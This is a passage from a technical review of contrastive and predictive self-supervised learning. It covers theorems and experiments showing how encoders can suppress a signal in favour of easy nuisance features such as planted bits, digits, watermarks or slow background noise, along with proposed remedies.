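The theorem's training objective is to make the two views' vectors agree as much as possible while the encoder's r outputs have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation, as in slow feature analysis. Vectors that meet these constraints are called whitened. Luthra and colleagues prove that the optimal encoder keeps the r modes with the largest eigenvalues, provided the r-th largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. Each output adds its own stability to the objective. The total for r uncorrelated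 outputs can't exceed the sum of the r largest eigenvalues, and only the corresponding modes, or mixtures of them, reach that sum.

A task survives to the extent that it lies in the modes that the encoder keeps. For a yes-or-no label coded as ±1, with both answers equally common, let η(x) be the expected label given the view x. If βⱼ is the correlation-like overlap between η and the j-th mode, the encoder captures

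B = β₁² + β₂² + … + βᵣ²

When a single view determines the label, B ranges from 0, where the encoding loses the label, to 1, where a linear probe can recover it fully. Luthra and colleagues also bound the error of a classifier that assigns each vector to the class whose average vector is nearest. If B is above 0, this bound approaches 1 − B as the number of labelled examples grows.

In the lamp example, any function of the wallpaper is the same in both views and has eigenvalue 1. With 1,024 patterns, there are 1,023 uncorrelated such functions besides the constant. The lamp is the same in both views with probability 0.9 and different with probability 0.1, so its eigenvalue is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An encoder with at most 1,023 outputs therefore stores only the wallpaper, and B = 0 for the lamp.

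The objective can favor a redundant output over an informative one. An encoder with eleven outputs could describe the scene completely by using ten to number the wallpaper in binary and the eleventh to represent the lamp. Its objective would be 10.8. Replacing the lamp output with a redundant fact about the wallpaper, such as whether the first two binary digits agree, raises the objective to 11.

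An optimal encoder can leave out the lamp even with a 1,024th output. Some functions combine the lamp and the wallpaper, for example by giving the lamp's state for half of the wallpapers and its opposite for the other half. There are 1,023 uncorrelated functions of this type, and they have the same eigenvalue as the lamp, 0.8, so an optimal encoder can use one of them instead. It must include the lamp only when it has 2,047 outputs, which is enough for every function of the scene.

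However, this theorem is about a whitened objective, not InfoNCE. The whitened objective adds up the stability of separate outputs and does not reward new information. Under InfoNCE with an unrestricted score, storing the lamp as well as the wallpaper still lowers the loss. The theorem therefore proves that a signal can be lost under a close relative of InfoNCE, but only suggests that this can happen under InfoNCE itself.

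The account does describe some trained networks well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, Luthra and colleagues estimated the stable modes without using labels and predicted how much of each attribute an encoder had captured. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the median prediction error was below 0.05 on the scale of B. Their main experiments used encoders trained with methods that, unlike InfoNCE, use no negatives.

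### Recovering content when augmentation changes the nuisance

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that if the nuisance changes between the two views, an optimal encoder keeps all of the content, which both views share exactly, and none of the style, which augmentation may change.

The theorem allows style to depend on content, and allows augmentation to change only some of the style variables at a time, as long as each has a positive chance of changing. It requires that:

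- content and style vary continuously and together determine the observation through a smooth, invertible function;
- every combination of content and style can occur;
- the encoder is smooth and has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables.

The encoder minimises a loss equal to the distance between the vectors in a pair minus the entropy of all its vectors, a measure of how widely they spread. InfoNCE approaches this kind of objective as the number of negatives grows.

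The proof first constructs an optimal encoder, using a known technique to turn the content into a vector that is uniform over a cube. The encoder is optimal because the vector does not depend on style, so the two views always get the same vector, and because no distribution on the cube has higher entropy than the uniform one. Any other optimal encoder must also give the two views the same vector and have uniform output. Its output can depend only on content, since if it depended on a style variable anywhere, the two views would sometimes get different vectors. A smooth function that turns the content into a uniform distribution of the same dimension has to be one-to-one, so the encoder loses none of the content.

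Proposition 1 allows an optimal encoder to suppress a feature that both views share, which seems to contradict this, but the two results assume different sizes for the encoder's output. In Proposition 1, a single feature fills the whole output, leaving no room for the rest. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the output large enough to hold all the content, and the entropy term then rewards the encoder for using that space.

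Their simulations with InfoNCE had five content and five style variables. They measured recovery by R², the share of a variable's variation that can be predicted from the encoder's vectors. R² for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. R² for style rose from 0.07, when all the variables were independent and style always changed, to 0.80 in the most complex setting, where content influenced style. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because content that influences style also helps to predict it.

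Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees that an optimal encoder stores a nuisance background that augmentation leaves unchanged, because that background counts as content. The encoder also keeps the signal, such as an object that both views share, for the same reason.

### Recovering a signal that changes at random

The requirement that both views share the signal exactly rules out most sequences, because a moving object or a lamp changes between the context and the target. A learner then faces a harder problem, as random changes in the signal and random noise in the observation both make the next frame partly unpredictable. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, prove that common training objectives can tell the two apart. Their theorem has these assumptions:

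- The nuisance is private. For someone who knows the current signal, the context gives no further information about the nuisance.
- Given the context, the signal follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution, and so does the learned model of the representation.
- Different contexts shift the prediction in every direction in which the signal can vary, and no part of the signal's description is redundant.
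- Training reaches a global optimum. There, the learned model matches the actual distribution of the vectors, and the vectors keep all the information that the context and the signal share.

The conclusion is simplest for normal distributions with a fixed variance, where s = Az + b. Here s is the signal, z is the encoder's vector, and A and b are constants, so a linear probe could recover the signal from z without error.

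With one-dimensional variables the proof is short. Let the signal have mean μ(c) in context c and variance σ². Comparing two contexts gives

log [ p(s|c₁) / p(s|c₀) ] = (μ(c₁) − μ(c₀)) s/σ² + constant

which is linear in s. Because the encoder has kept all the predictive information, the same ratio computed from z must have the same value. The model of z is also normal with a fixed variance, so that ratio is linear in z. Setting the two equal makes s a linear function of z. With more dimensions, each additional context supplies another equation, and the assumption about varied contexts ensures that there are enough of them. Mikulasch and Zenke also had a computer check the steps that follow the mutual-information argument, using the proof language Lean.

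The strongest assumption is that the encoder is globally optimal, and they relax it in a further theorem for normally distributed signals. Suppose that the context predicts a share ρ² of the signal's variance and the objective falls Δ nats short of its maximum. Then the squared error of the best linear readout is at most (e^(2Δ) − 1)/ρ². For five signal variables of variance 1 and ρ² = 0.81, a shortfall of 0.05 nats limits the error to 0.13, compared with a total variance of 5. At a shortfall of 0.81 nats, about a fifth of the 4.15 nats of information that the context and signal share, the bound exceeds the total variance and no longer constrains the error.

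How close training comes to the optimum depends heavily on how it estimates entropy. Mikulasch and Zenke simulated sequences of five steps in which the signal had a persistence of 0.9 and 15 nuisance variables were new at every step. The encoder had as many outputs as there were signal variables. The table gives the R² for the signal:

| Entropy estimator | 5 signal variables | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
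| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The kernel density estimator, which measures how crowded each vector's neighbourhood is, performed worst, even though it used batches of 4,096 sequences and the others used 256. Mikulasch and Zenke relate this estimator to SimCLR, so the version of the objective closest to InfoNCE fell furthest short of the theorem's result. The log-determinant estimator, which they relate to VICReg, assumes normally distributed vectors, and these simulations happened to satisfy that assumption.

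A persistent nuisance violates the assumption of privacy. In the lamp example, someone who already knows the lamp's current state can still learn the current wallpaper from the context. If we count the wallpaper as part of the signal to avoid this violation, a theorem of this kind implies that the encoder recovers the wallpaper too. The result of von Kügelgen and colleagues already implies this for a background that never changes.

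Mikulasch and Zenke tested what happens as privacy gradually fails. They gave the encoder five outputs for five signal variables and made two of the five nuisance variables persist from step to step. At a persistence of 0.5, only the kernel density version encoded a noticeable part of this nuisance, with an R² of 0.20. At 0.8, all four versions did, with R² from 0.29 to 0.60, and their R² for the signal fell to between 0.60 and 0.88. The nuisance was still less persistent than the signal. A fixed background would be more persistent than the signal, so by the spectral account it should take priority.

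The theorem does not guarantee that the encoder discards nuisance variables, even private ones. If the encoder has more outputs than the signal has dimensions, the spare outputs can hold nuisance, and the entropy term favours filling them over leaving them constant. For normal distributions with a fixed variance, Mikulasch and Zenke prove that a linear change of coordinates separates the encoder's output vector into the signal and a remainder independent of it. The nuisance then does not harm a linear probe trained on plenty of labelled data.

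They found such leftover nuisance information in an experiment with pairs of rendered images. The lighting and background colour were related across each pair, while the object's position, rotation and colour were not. With ten outputs and the Stein estimator, R² was at least 0.94 for each related factor, but it was also 0.64 for one coordinate of the object's position and 0.43 for the object's colour, both private nuisances. The log-determinant version kept almost no nuisance information but recovered the spotlight's colour poorly, with an R² of 0.57.

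### What selects among optimal encoders

If several encoders reach the same minimum, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. One possibility is a bias toward simple solutions, which Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* They use a linear model trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse. Each example in their data has a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as grass or forest, and noise. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples, so many settings of the weights can reach the same minimum.

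Their first theorem applies when the encoder has too few outputs to represent every feature. If enough other features vary more across the data than the class does, some global minimiser of the loss still encodes the class, but the one with the smallest sum of squared weights does not encode it at all. In simulations with gradient descent, the usual training procedure, the trained weights also stopped responding to the class once the variance of an irrelevant feature exceeded that of the class.

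A larger output doesn't always prevent this. Another of their theorems assumes enough irrelevant features that almost every example has its own, and augmentation that slightly disturbs the class but leaves the irrelevant feature intact. The smallest-weight minimiser then does not encode the class, however many outputs it has. This resembles the case where every sequence has its own wallpaper and only the lamp changes.

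These theorems show how storing a nuisance can lead an encoder to lose the signal, but they rely on the preference for small weights. Xue and colleagues only conjecture that gradient descent has this preference in contrastive learning. They note that the question is open even for matrix factorisation, a simpler problem to which their supervised version of the loss can be reduced.

The network's design also matters because it creates an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that make some functions easier to represent or learn than others. A convolutional network, for example, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues from simple experiments and theoretical examples that a theory must include this bias to explain the success of contrastive learning. The paper derives guarantees that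 account for the bias in linear representations, but leaves even simple multilayer networks as an open problem.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder with limited capacity recovers groupings of the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This could help or hurt a user, because an architecture suited to textures may favour wallpaper, while one suited to small moving objects may ignore it.

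More data does not always remove the dependence on architecture. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies when an encoder recovers the geometry of the hidden variables behind the data. Recovery depends on whether the sampled data meet a diversity condition. When they don't, the contrastive loss doesn't determine the geometry, and in the paper's experiments no amount of data made up for a lack of structural constraints on the encoder.

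*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that learn a representation from video before they learn to act. It proves that when the videos contain exogenous noise, no method of learning from them is efficient in the worst case. Exogenous noise means changes in the scene that are unrelated to the agent's situation but may follow a pattern over time. Intuitively, the data can be ambiguous because a video shows several things that change predictably and may not indicate which of them matters to the agent.

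The paper also compares two methods on a small constructed problem, in which the noise alternates between 0 and 1 at each step and is therefore perfectly predictable. The learner chooses between a decoder that extracts the true state and one that extracts only the noise. A temporal contrastive loss has the same value for both decoders, however little of the observation the noise affects. Forward modelling, which predicts the next observation, favours the true state as long as the noise affects less than half of the observation. The hardness result covers both methods, but in this problem the contrastive loss fails with much less noise.

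## Image experiments with planted competing features

The theorems show that an encoder can minimize a contrastive loss while storing only a nuisance, but not how often trained networks do so. Experimenters test this directly by planting an artificial feature in existing images, shared by both views of each image, and training an encoder on them without labels. A linear probe then measures how much of the original content the encoder still represents. Because the experimenters control the size of the planted feature, they can also measure how much more of that content the encoder loses as the feature grows.

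Low probe accuracy might only mean that the planted feature covers up the content. To check this, several of these experiments include a second network trained with labels on the same altered images. If that network still recognises the objects, the content was available and the contrastive encoder failed to learn it.

### Overlaid digits and digits of unequal size

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three image datasets with competing features. For DigitOnImageNet, they pasted nine copies of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, at fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before making the two views. They varied the number of different digit images used across the dataset. As this number grew, a probe on SimCLR's vectors recognised digits better and objects much worse. Networks trained with labels recognised the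 objects about equally well throughout.

The number of digit images plays the same role as the number of wallpapers in the lamp example. With more digit images, fewer negatives share the anchor's digit, so the encoder needs less information from the photograph to identify the positive.

MultiDigits puts two digits on an empty canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit always measures 20 × 20 pixels, while the other grows from that size to 80 × 80. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a linear probe at recognising the small digit:

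| Size of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the encoder represented small digits barely better than an untrained network did. Its accuracy on the growing digit never fell below 98.7%. The large digit didn't interfere during the test, because Chen, Luo and Li trained and tested the probe on canvases that held a single digit. The small digit also didn't become rarer in the cropped views, since its chance of appearing in a crop doesn't depend on the size of the other digit.

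Putting several digits in an image did little harm by itself. A probe still reached about 99% accuracy with eight digits of equal size, and 96.4% with sixteen digits placed at random. The encoder failed to represent a digit only when another digit dominated the image.

### Random bits

RandBit gives the closest control over the size of the planted feature. Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image, wrote it as n binary digits, and added each digit as its own extra channel beside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. Augmentation altered only the original channels, so the two views of an image always carried the same integer.

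On MNIST, a few added bits sharply cut the probe's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the encoder ignored the colour channels completely before the number of added bits reached 15. That figure slightly overstates the planted information because some images drew the same integer. ImageNet gave similar results. Changing the contrastive loss, changing the batch size and using MoCo's memory of earlier negatives all failed to prevent the problem. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave a worse encoder when there were no added bits.

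The same bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder of the same size, which learns to compress each image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. The bits don't help it reconstruct the rest of the image, so it still has to encode the rest.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Chen, Luo and Li think the failure is related to saturation. The part of the loss that spreads vectors apart, which Wang and Isola call uniformity, stops improving once the vectors carry a few bits of information. They measured this by training encoders on that part alone, using images made only of random bits. Each fixed increase in the number of bits learned before the loss levelled off required multiplying the batch size. They estimate that learning 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

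With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible integers, and a batch of 1,024 images gives each anchor 2,046 negatives. At 5 bits, about 64 of those negatives share the anchor's integer, so the encoder has to use the image to distinguish the positive from them. At 11 bits, about one negative shares it, and at 15 bits, only about 3% of the sets of negatives contain any that do. Each added bit halves the number of matching negatives, and the batch must double to restore it, which explains the exponential growth.

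Saturation probably isn't the whole explanation. In RandBit, accuracy began to fall after only a few bits, when many negatives still shared the image's planted bits and the loss still rewarded the encoder for using the image itself. An encoder that learns the easy bits first may then learn other features slowly, even while the loss still rewards them. In DigitOnImageNet, batch size barely affected the trade-off between digits and objects, though larger batches contain more negatives with the same digit. This is weaker evidence against saturation as the full explanation, because quadrupling the batch size offsets only two bits of planted information.

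### Lower loss and worse recognition of shape

If an easy feature can crowd out a harder one, a lower loss may not mean a better encoder. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* tested this on two datasets. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset contains 100,000 images of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Each STL-digits image has nine copies of an MNIST digit over a photograph from STL-10, which has ten object classes.

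The study trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with different settings, and compared their InfoNCE losses with the errors of linear probes. Linear probes on encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour and on the digit, but more on shape, texture and the photographed object.

The encoders in these correlations were trained at different temperatures and with negatives of different difficulty, so they were trained on different versions of the loss. The study computed all the losses at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. The results therefore show that one can't rank encoders by their loss, but they don't show that further training would make a given encoder worse. Seven encoders is also a small sample for a correlation.

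The same runs show how the difficulty of the matching task affects what an encoder learns. The study made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling more negatives that resemble the anchor. When the task was easy, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Making it harder improved how well they represented shape and texture, but they represented colour less well. Colour is the easiest of the three features, since a probe can read it fairly well even from an untrained network.

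On STL-digits, harder tasks likewise improved object recognition and worsened digit recognition. When the task was too easy, a probe recognised objects less accurately after training than before, so training had made the object information less accessible.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, repeated the Trifeature experiment and added a dataset called CIFAR-MNIST, in which an MNIST digit forms a fourth channel beside the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Their probes on SimCLR encoders gave these accuracies (%):

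| Feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature: shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |
| Trifeature: texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Trifeature: colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-MNIST: object | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-MNIST: digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |

The suppression is clear, since chance accuracy for the photographed objects is 10%. The trade-off is less consistent than in the original study, because colour accuracy never dropped and shape accuracy was highest at the middle temperature. The useful range of temperatures evidently depends on the data and training, so it would be hard to find without labels for the suppressed feature.

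The choice of method also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, reached 77% on the objects of CIFAR-MNIST and 85% on shape. MoCo's memory had not helped in RandBit, so the benefit may depend on how easy the competing feature is to learn.

### Implicit feature modification

Adjusting the temperature tends to replace one learned feature with another. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proposes implicit feature modification, a method intended to keep both. It weakens the features the encoder currently uses to identify the positive, and trains the encoder to identify the positive both with and without this change.

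The method alters the vectors and leaves the images alone. Imagine an adversary who may move each candidate's vector by a distance of at most ε, in whichever direction raises the loss most. The loss depends on a candidate only through its dot product with the anchor's vector v. The adversary's best move is therefore to push the positive directly against v and each negative directly along it. Because v has length 1, this lowers the positive's dot product by ε and raises each negative's by ε. Dividing by the temperature gives the changed logits, the numbers that go into the exponentials:

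L_ε = −log [ exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((v·vᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ]

Here v⁺ is the positive's vector and the vᵢ are the negatives' vectors. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The method requires no extra computation because the formula gives the adversary's best move exactly.

In the earlier example, the encoder had almost solved a set of four candidates with scores 56, 4, 2 and 2, and the loss was 0.19 bits. If ε/τ is 0.69, the change halves the positive's score and doubles the others, giving 28, 8, 4 and 4. The positive's probability drops from 0.875 to 0.64 and the loss rises to 0.65 bits, so a set that had nearly stopped influencing the encoder produces a larger gradient again.

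The formula also suggests a limit to what this change can do. The loss depends only on the ratios between exponentiated scores, so the change is equivalent to leaving the positive's score alone and counting each negative e^(2ε/τ) times, here four. A batch four times as large would contain new negatives, some of which might share the planted feature with the anchor. Repeating the old negatives adds none of these, so the encoder may be able to compensate for the change by pushing images that differ in the same easy feature further apart.

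On Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved the average accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly but did not harm digit recognition. The gains on ordinary photographs were also small. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at ε = 0.05 and to 80.7% at ε = 0.2. On lung scans, the share of variance that a probe explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some other measures showed no statistically significant improvement.

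Zhang and colleagues independently tested implicit feature modification and found that its effect depended on the dataset. With the temperature tuned for each method, it raised shape accuracy on Trifeature from 81% to 99%. On CIFAR-MNIST, it reached only 11% accuracy on the objects, compared with 29% for plain SimCLR. Feature dropout, an earlier method that disturbs the input pixels instead of the vectors, reached 78% on the objects but lowered digit accuracy from 98% to 86%. It also left all three Trifeature accuracies below 80%.

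The paper's remedy, multistage contrastive learning, trains one encoder, groups the images into clusters by their vectors, and then trains a second encoder whose negatives all come from the anchor's cluster. Images in a cluster tend to share the features that the first encoder learned, so the second has to find others. After further rounds, the method joins the vectors from all the encoders into one, which preserves the features learned early. With three stages and five clusters per stage, it reached 87% on the objects and 99% on the digits.

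Each stage trained for as long as the single SimCLR encoder did, so the multistage method had three times the training and produced a vector three times as long. But the extra training can't easily explain the whole gain. In a run with only two clusters per stage, the objects stayed largely suppressed through stage 4, then emerged abruptly at stage 5. Further training made little difference until the clusters were fine enough that the digit no longer distinguished the images within them.

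### Adding a reconstruction task

The variational autoencoder's resistance to random bits suggests training the encoder to reconstruct the image as well. Li, Fan and colleagues do this in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, with a method they call predictive contrastive learning. Alongside the usual contrastive task, the method hides random patches of an image, and a decoder has to fill them in from the encoder's output. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus ten times the squared reconstruction error. Training starts with reconstruction alone and then combines the two tasks, and the user discards the decoder afterwards.

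Li and colleagues tested it on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, where each image shows an MNIST digit in front of a randomly chosen STL-10 photograph. They froze the encoders and trained classifiers on top, with these accuracies (%):

| Training method | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9 | 47.3 |
| MoCo | 15.7 | 48.5 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 15.8 | 35.2 |
| BYOL | 15.5 | 49.0 |
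| Predictive contrastive learning | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Labels for both features | 93.0 | 54.5 |

Contrastive predictive coding lost the digit information as completely as the methods based on two views. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also lost it. Adding reconstruction recovered most of the digit information but lowered accuracy on the background by one or two percentage points compared with SimCLR and MoCo.

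The encoder suppresses the digit here but favored it in STL-digits, although both datasets combine MNIST digits with STL-10 photographs. STL-digits repeats the digit nine times, which probably makes it the easier cue. Which feature an encoder suppresses seems to depend more on how the features appear in the images than on whether they are digits or objects.

When Li and colleagues doubled SimCLR's output from 512 to 1,024 dimensions, digit accuracy stayed at about 16%, so lack of room in the encoder's output doesn't explain the loss of the digit. They attribute it to training getting stuck. If an encoder is optimal for a small output, padding its vectors with zeros to fit a larger output leaves all dot products the same, so the loss is unchanged and its gradient is still zero. The padded encoder captures no more information than the small one, and its loss can be very close to the minimum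 for the larger output. But their proof allows this point to be a saddle, where the loss still falls in some direction, so it doesn't show that training can't escape.

Training with labels also repaired the damage easily. When Li and colleagues then trained the whole encoder on labelled digits, all the methods reached 92% to 94% accuracy. Suppression matters most to users who keep the encoder frozen or have few labels.

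Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, made the planted feature even easier to use by giving each image its own watermark, a patch of random pixels covering the top-left ninth of the picture. They compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and with their own method, the zero-flow encoder.

The zero-flow encoder learns a vector for one view that predicts the other view as well as the first view itself would. To check this, the method trains a flow model, which learns velocities that carry samples from one probability distribution to another. For the kind of flow they use, the velocity halfway along is zero everywhere exactly when the two distributions are identical. Training therefore pushes that velocity towards zero. Linear probes gave these accuracies (%):

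| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

When SimCLR was trained on watermarked CIFAR-10 images, its loss quickly dropped towards zero, as expected when a mark in the corner identifies each image. Its accuracy, however, was the same as that of a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

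The conditions strongly favoured the shortcut. The random crops kept at least 80% of the image's area, so part of the watermark survived in every view, and the augmentation didn't alter colours. The encoder had only three convolutional layers and trained for 5,000 steps, which explains the low ImageNet scores even without watermarks. SimCLR did much better than the other two methods on clean images, so switching to either of them for protection against the shortcut would mean worse performance on clean images.

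Wang and colleagues also reconstructed watermarked images from the encoders' vectors. The watermark, a nuisance feature, appeared in the reconstructions from both SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder, but only the zero-flow encoder's vectors also preserved the structure of the rest of the image.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

In contrastive training on images and text, the positive pair is a photograph and its caption, so an experimenter can plant a feature in only one of them. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, used this to test whether it matters that both contain the feature. They used MNIST digits to write a number across the top of each photograph and appended the same number to its captions. One caption about a baseball player ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2".

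The experiments fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch. Both used Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two standard image collections with five captions per image. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a correct match appears in the top one, five and ten results when searching for captions from images and for images from captions. A perfect model scores 600.

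- With a unique number on every image and its captions, both models scored 600 as long as the test items also carried numbers. Without numbers, VSE++ fell to zero, and CLIP fell below its score before the extra training.
- With numbers on only the images or only the captions, CLIP scored as well as it did after ordinary training. VSE++ lost a little when the numbers were on the captions.
- With numbers drawn at random from a limited range, performance on unmarked test items fell further as the range grew. When every pair carried the same number, CLIP's score didn't change.

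These results are close to what the density ratio predicts. The numbers did harm only when they were shared within a pair and differed between pairs, and the harm grew with the amount of information they carried. The one-sided runs show that covering part of the photograph did not cause the harm.

Bleeker and colleagues conclude that VSE++ learned only the shortcut. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because it measures whether whole vectors match, not what a probe could decode from them. It also uses unmarked items, which were absent from the model's training. The CLIP result is still striking, because CLIP could already match captions to photographs and further training with a shortcut made it worse at this.

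They also tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. The second is a form of reconstruction for text, in which the model has to use its own vector for a caption to predict the vector that a separate language model gives the same caption. Both remedies improved matching, but neither matched the performance of training without planted numbers.

### Are planted features too artificial?

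Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, and say that it is very hard to control competing features in realistic collections of images. This limitation matters because planted features are unusually easy for an encoder to use when matching views. The random bits are identical in both views, appear at every pixel and are not augmented, while a real background changes with the crop and the lighting. A real background is also usually related to the object in front of it, so an encoder that represents grass has learned something about whether the image contains a cow. Random bits are unrelated to everything else in the image.

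These experiments can establish causation because, within each dataset, the original content stays the same while the planted feature changes, and networks trained with labels still learn that content. The damage increases with larger digits, more digit images or more bits, which is hard to explain except by competition between features. The experiments also refute the claim that a contrastive encoder will learn everything its views share. They can't show how often natural images contain a feature easy enough to learn that it has this effect, or how much it reduces accuracy there.

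Colour provides some evidence from natural images, where it occurs without being planted. Li and colleagues removed colour distortion from the augmentations and trained on ImageNet. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7%, and that of predictive contrastive learning, which adds reconstruction, fell from 71.0% to 65.9%. A network trained only to fill in missing patches was much weaker from the start but lost just 0.2 points, from 43.7% to 43.5%. The contrastive methods therefore lost more than one would expect from the reduced variety of training images alone. With all the augmentations in place, adding reconstruction gave no improvement over MoCo's 71.1%.

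Photographs of faces show a milder form of the effect. On FairFace, a collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, a classifier on SimCLR's frozen encoder reached 61.7% accuracy for ethnicity, 43.9% for age and 78.1% for gender. The age and gender figures are little better than the 42.1% and 76.8% that Li and colleagues obtained from a network trained only on ethnicity labels. Predictive contrastive learning raised age to 50.0% and gender to 87.2% and left ethnicity almost unchanged at 61.2%, so the photographs contained considerably more information about age and gender than the classifier could recover from SimCLR's features.

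## Experiments with slow noise in moving scenes

A nuisance added to still photographs is either the same in both views or different. In a video, an experimenter can choose whether it lasts for one frame, several frames, or the whole sequence. Video experiments can therefore test how a nuisance's persistence affects what an encoder stores, while keeping its brightness and content the same.

### A moving dot on a noisy background

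*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, which constructed the noise-copying encoder, also tested whether trained networks fail in the same way. Each video shows a dot moving around a square for 17 frames, and at every step the model receives an action that gives the dot's displacement. The models were trained on 1 million sequences. During the test, the encoder receives only the first frame. A predictor then takes the 16 actions one by one and produces a vector for each later frame, and a linear probe estimates the dot's position from these vectors.

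The noise was either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph laid over the frames. It either changed with every frame or stayed fixed within each sequence as a persistent nuisance.

The study trained two JEPAs. One used InfoNCE in the style of SimCLR, with negatives from other sequences, and the other used VICReg, which has no negatives. For comparison, it trained a model that reconstructs the frames and one that uses inverse dynamics, which means predicting the action between two consecutive frames from their vectors. For each kind and level of noise, the study tried 100 random training settings.

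All four methods located the dot well when there was no noise or when the noise changed with every frame, although reconstruction failed under changing random noise unless its settings were tuned to the noise level. With fixed noise, whether random pixels or photographs, both JEPAs failed. Reconstruction worked well up to noise 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics worked at every level.

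A further experiment rules out the possibility that the noise merely hid the dot. It used three dots, each in its own colour channel, so that none could cover another. The actions moved one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still within each sequence. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the square's side:

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
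|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The paper concludes that SimCLR and VICReg captured only the stationary dot. This fits VICReg, whose vectors were worse than an untrained network's for locating the controlled dot. The evidence for SimCLR is less clear. Even the network trained with labels had an error of 0.180 on the random dot, because its input shows where that dot starts but not how it will move. SimCLR's error was close to this for both moving dots, which suggests that its vectors roughly encoded where the dots started and that its predictor made little use of the actions.

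The experiment aimed to capture both the stationary dot and the controlled one, so the stationary dot was not a nuisance. Inverse dynamics failed to capture it because a dot that never moves provides no information about the action.

### Varying how long the noise lasts

Gulati and Nemenman repeated the moving-dot experiment with noise that could last for any length of time. They also tested a very different model, DySIB, training it on 1,000 videos of a real pendulum, each 60 frames long. DySIB compresses two consecutive frames into a few numbers and predicts the compressed version of the next two. Both models use InfoNCE, but the dot model scores each candidate by the similarity of two vectors, while DySIB scores it by the probability it assigns to the candidate's vector.

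At each pixel, the noise η, measured from its average, follows

ηₜ = α ηₜ₋₁ + √(1 − α²) ξₜ

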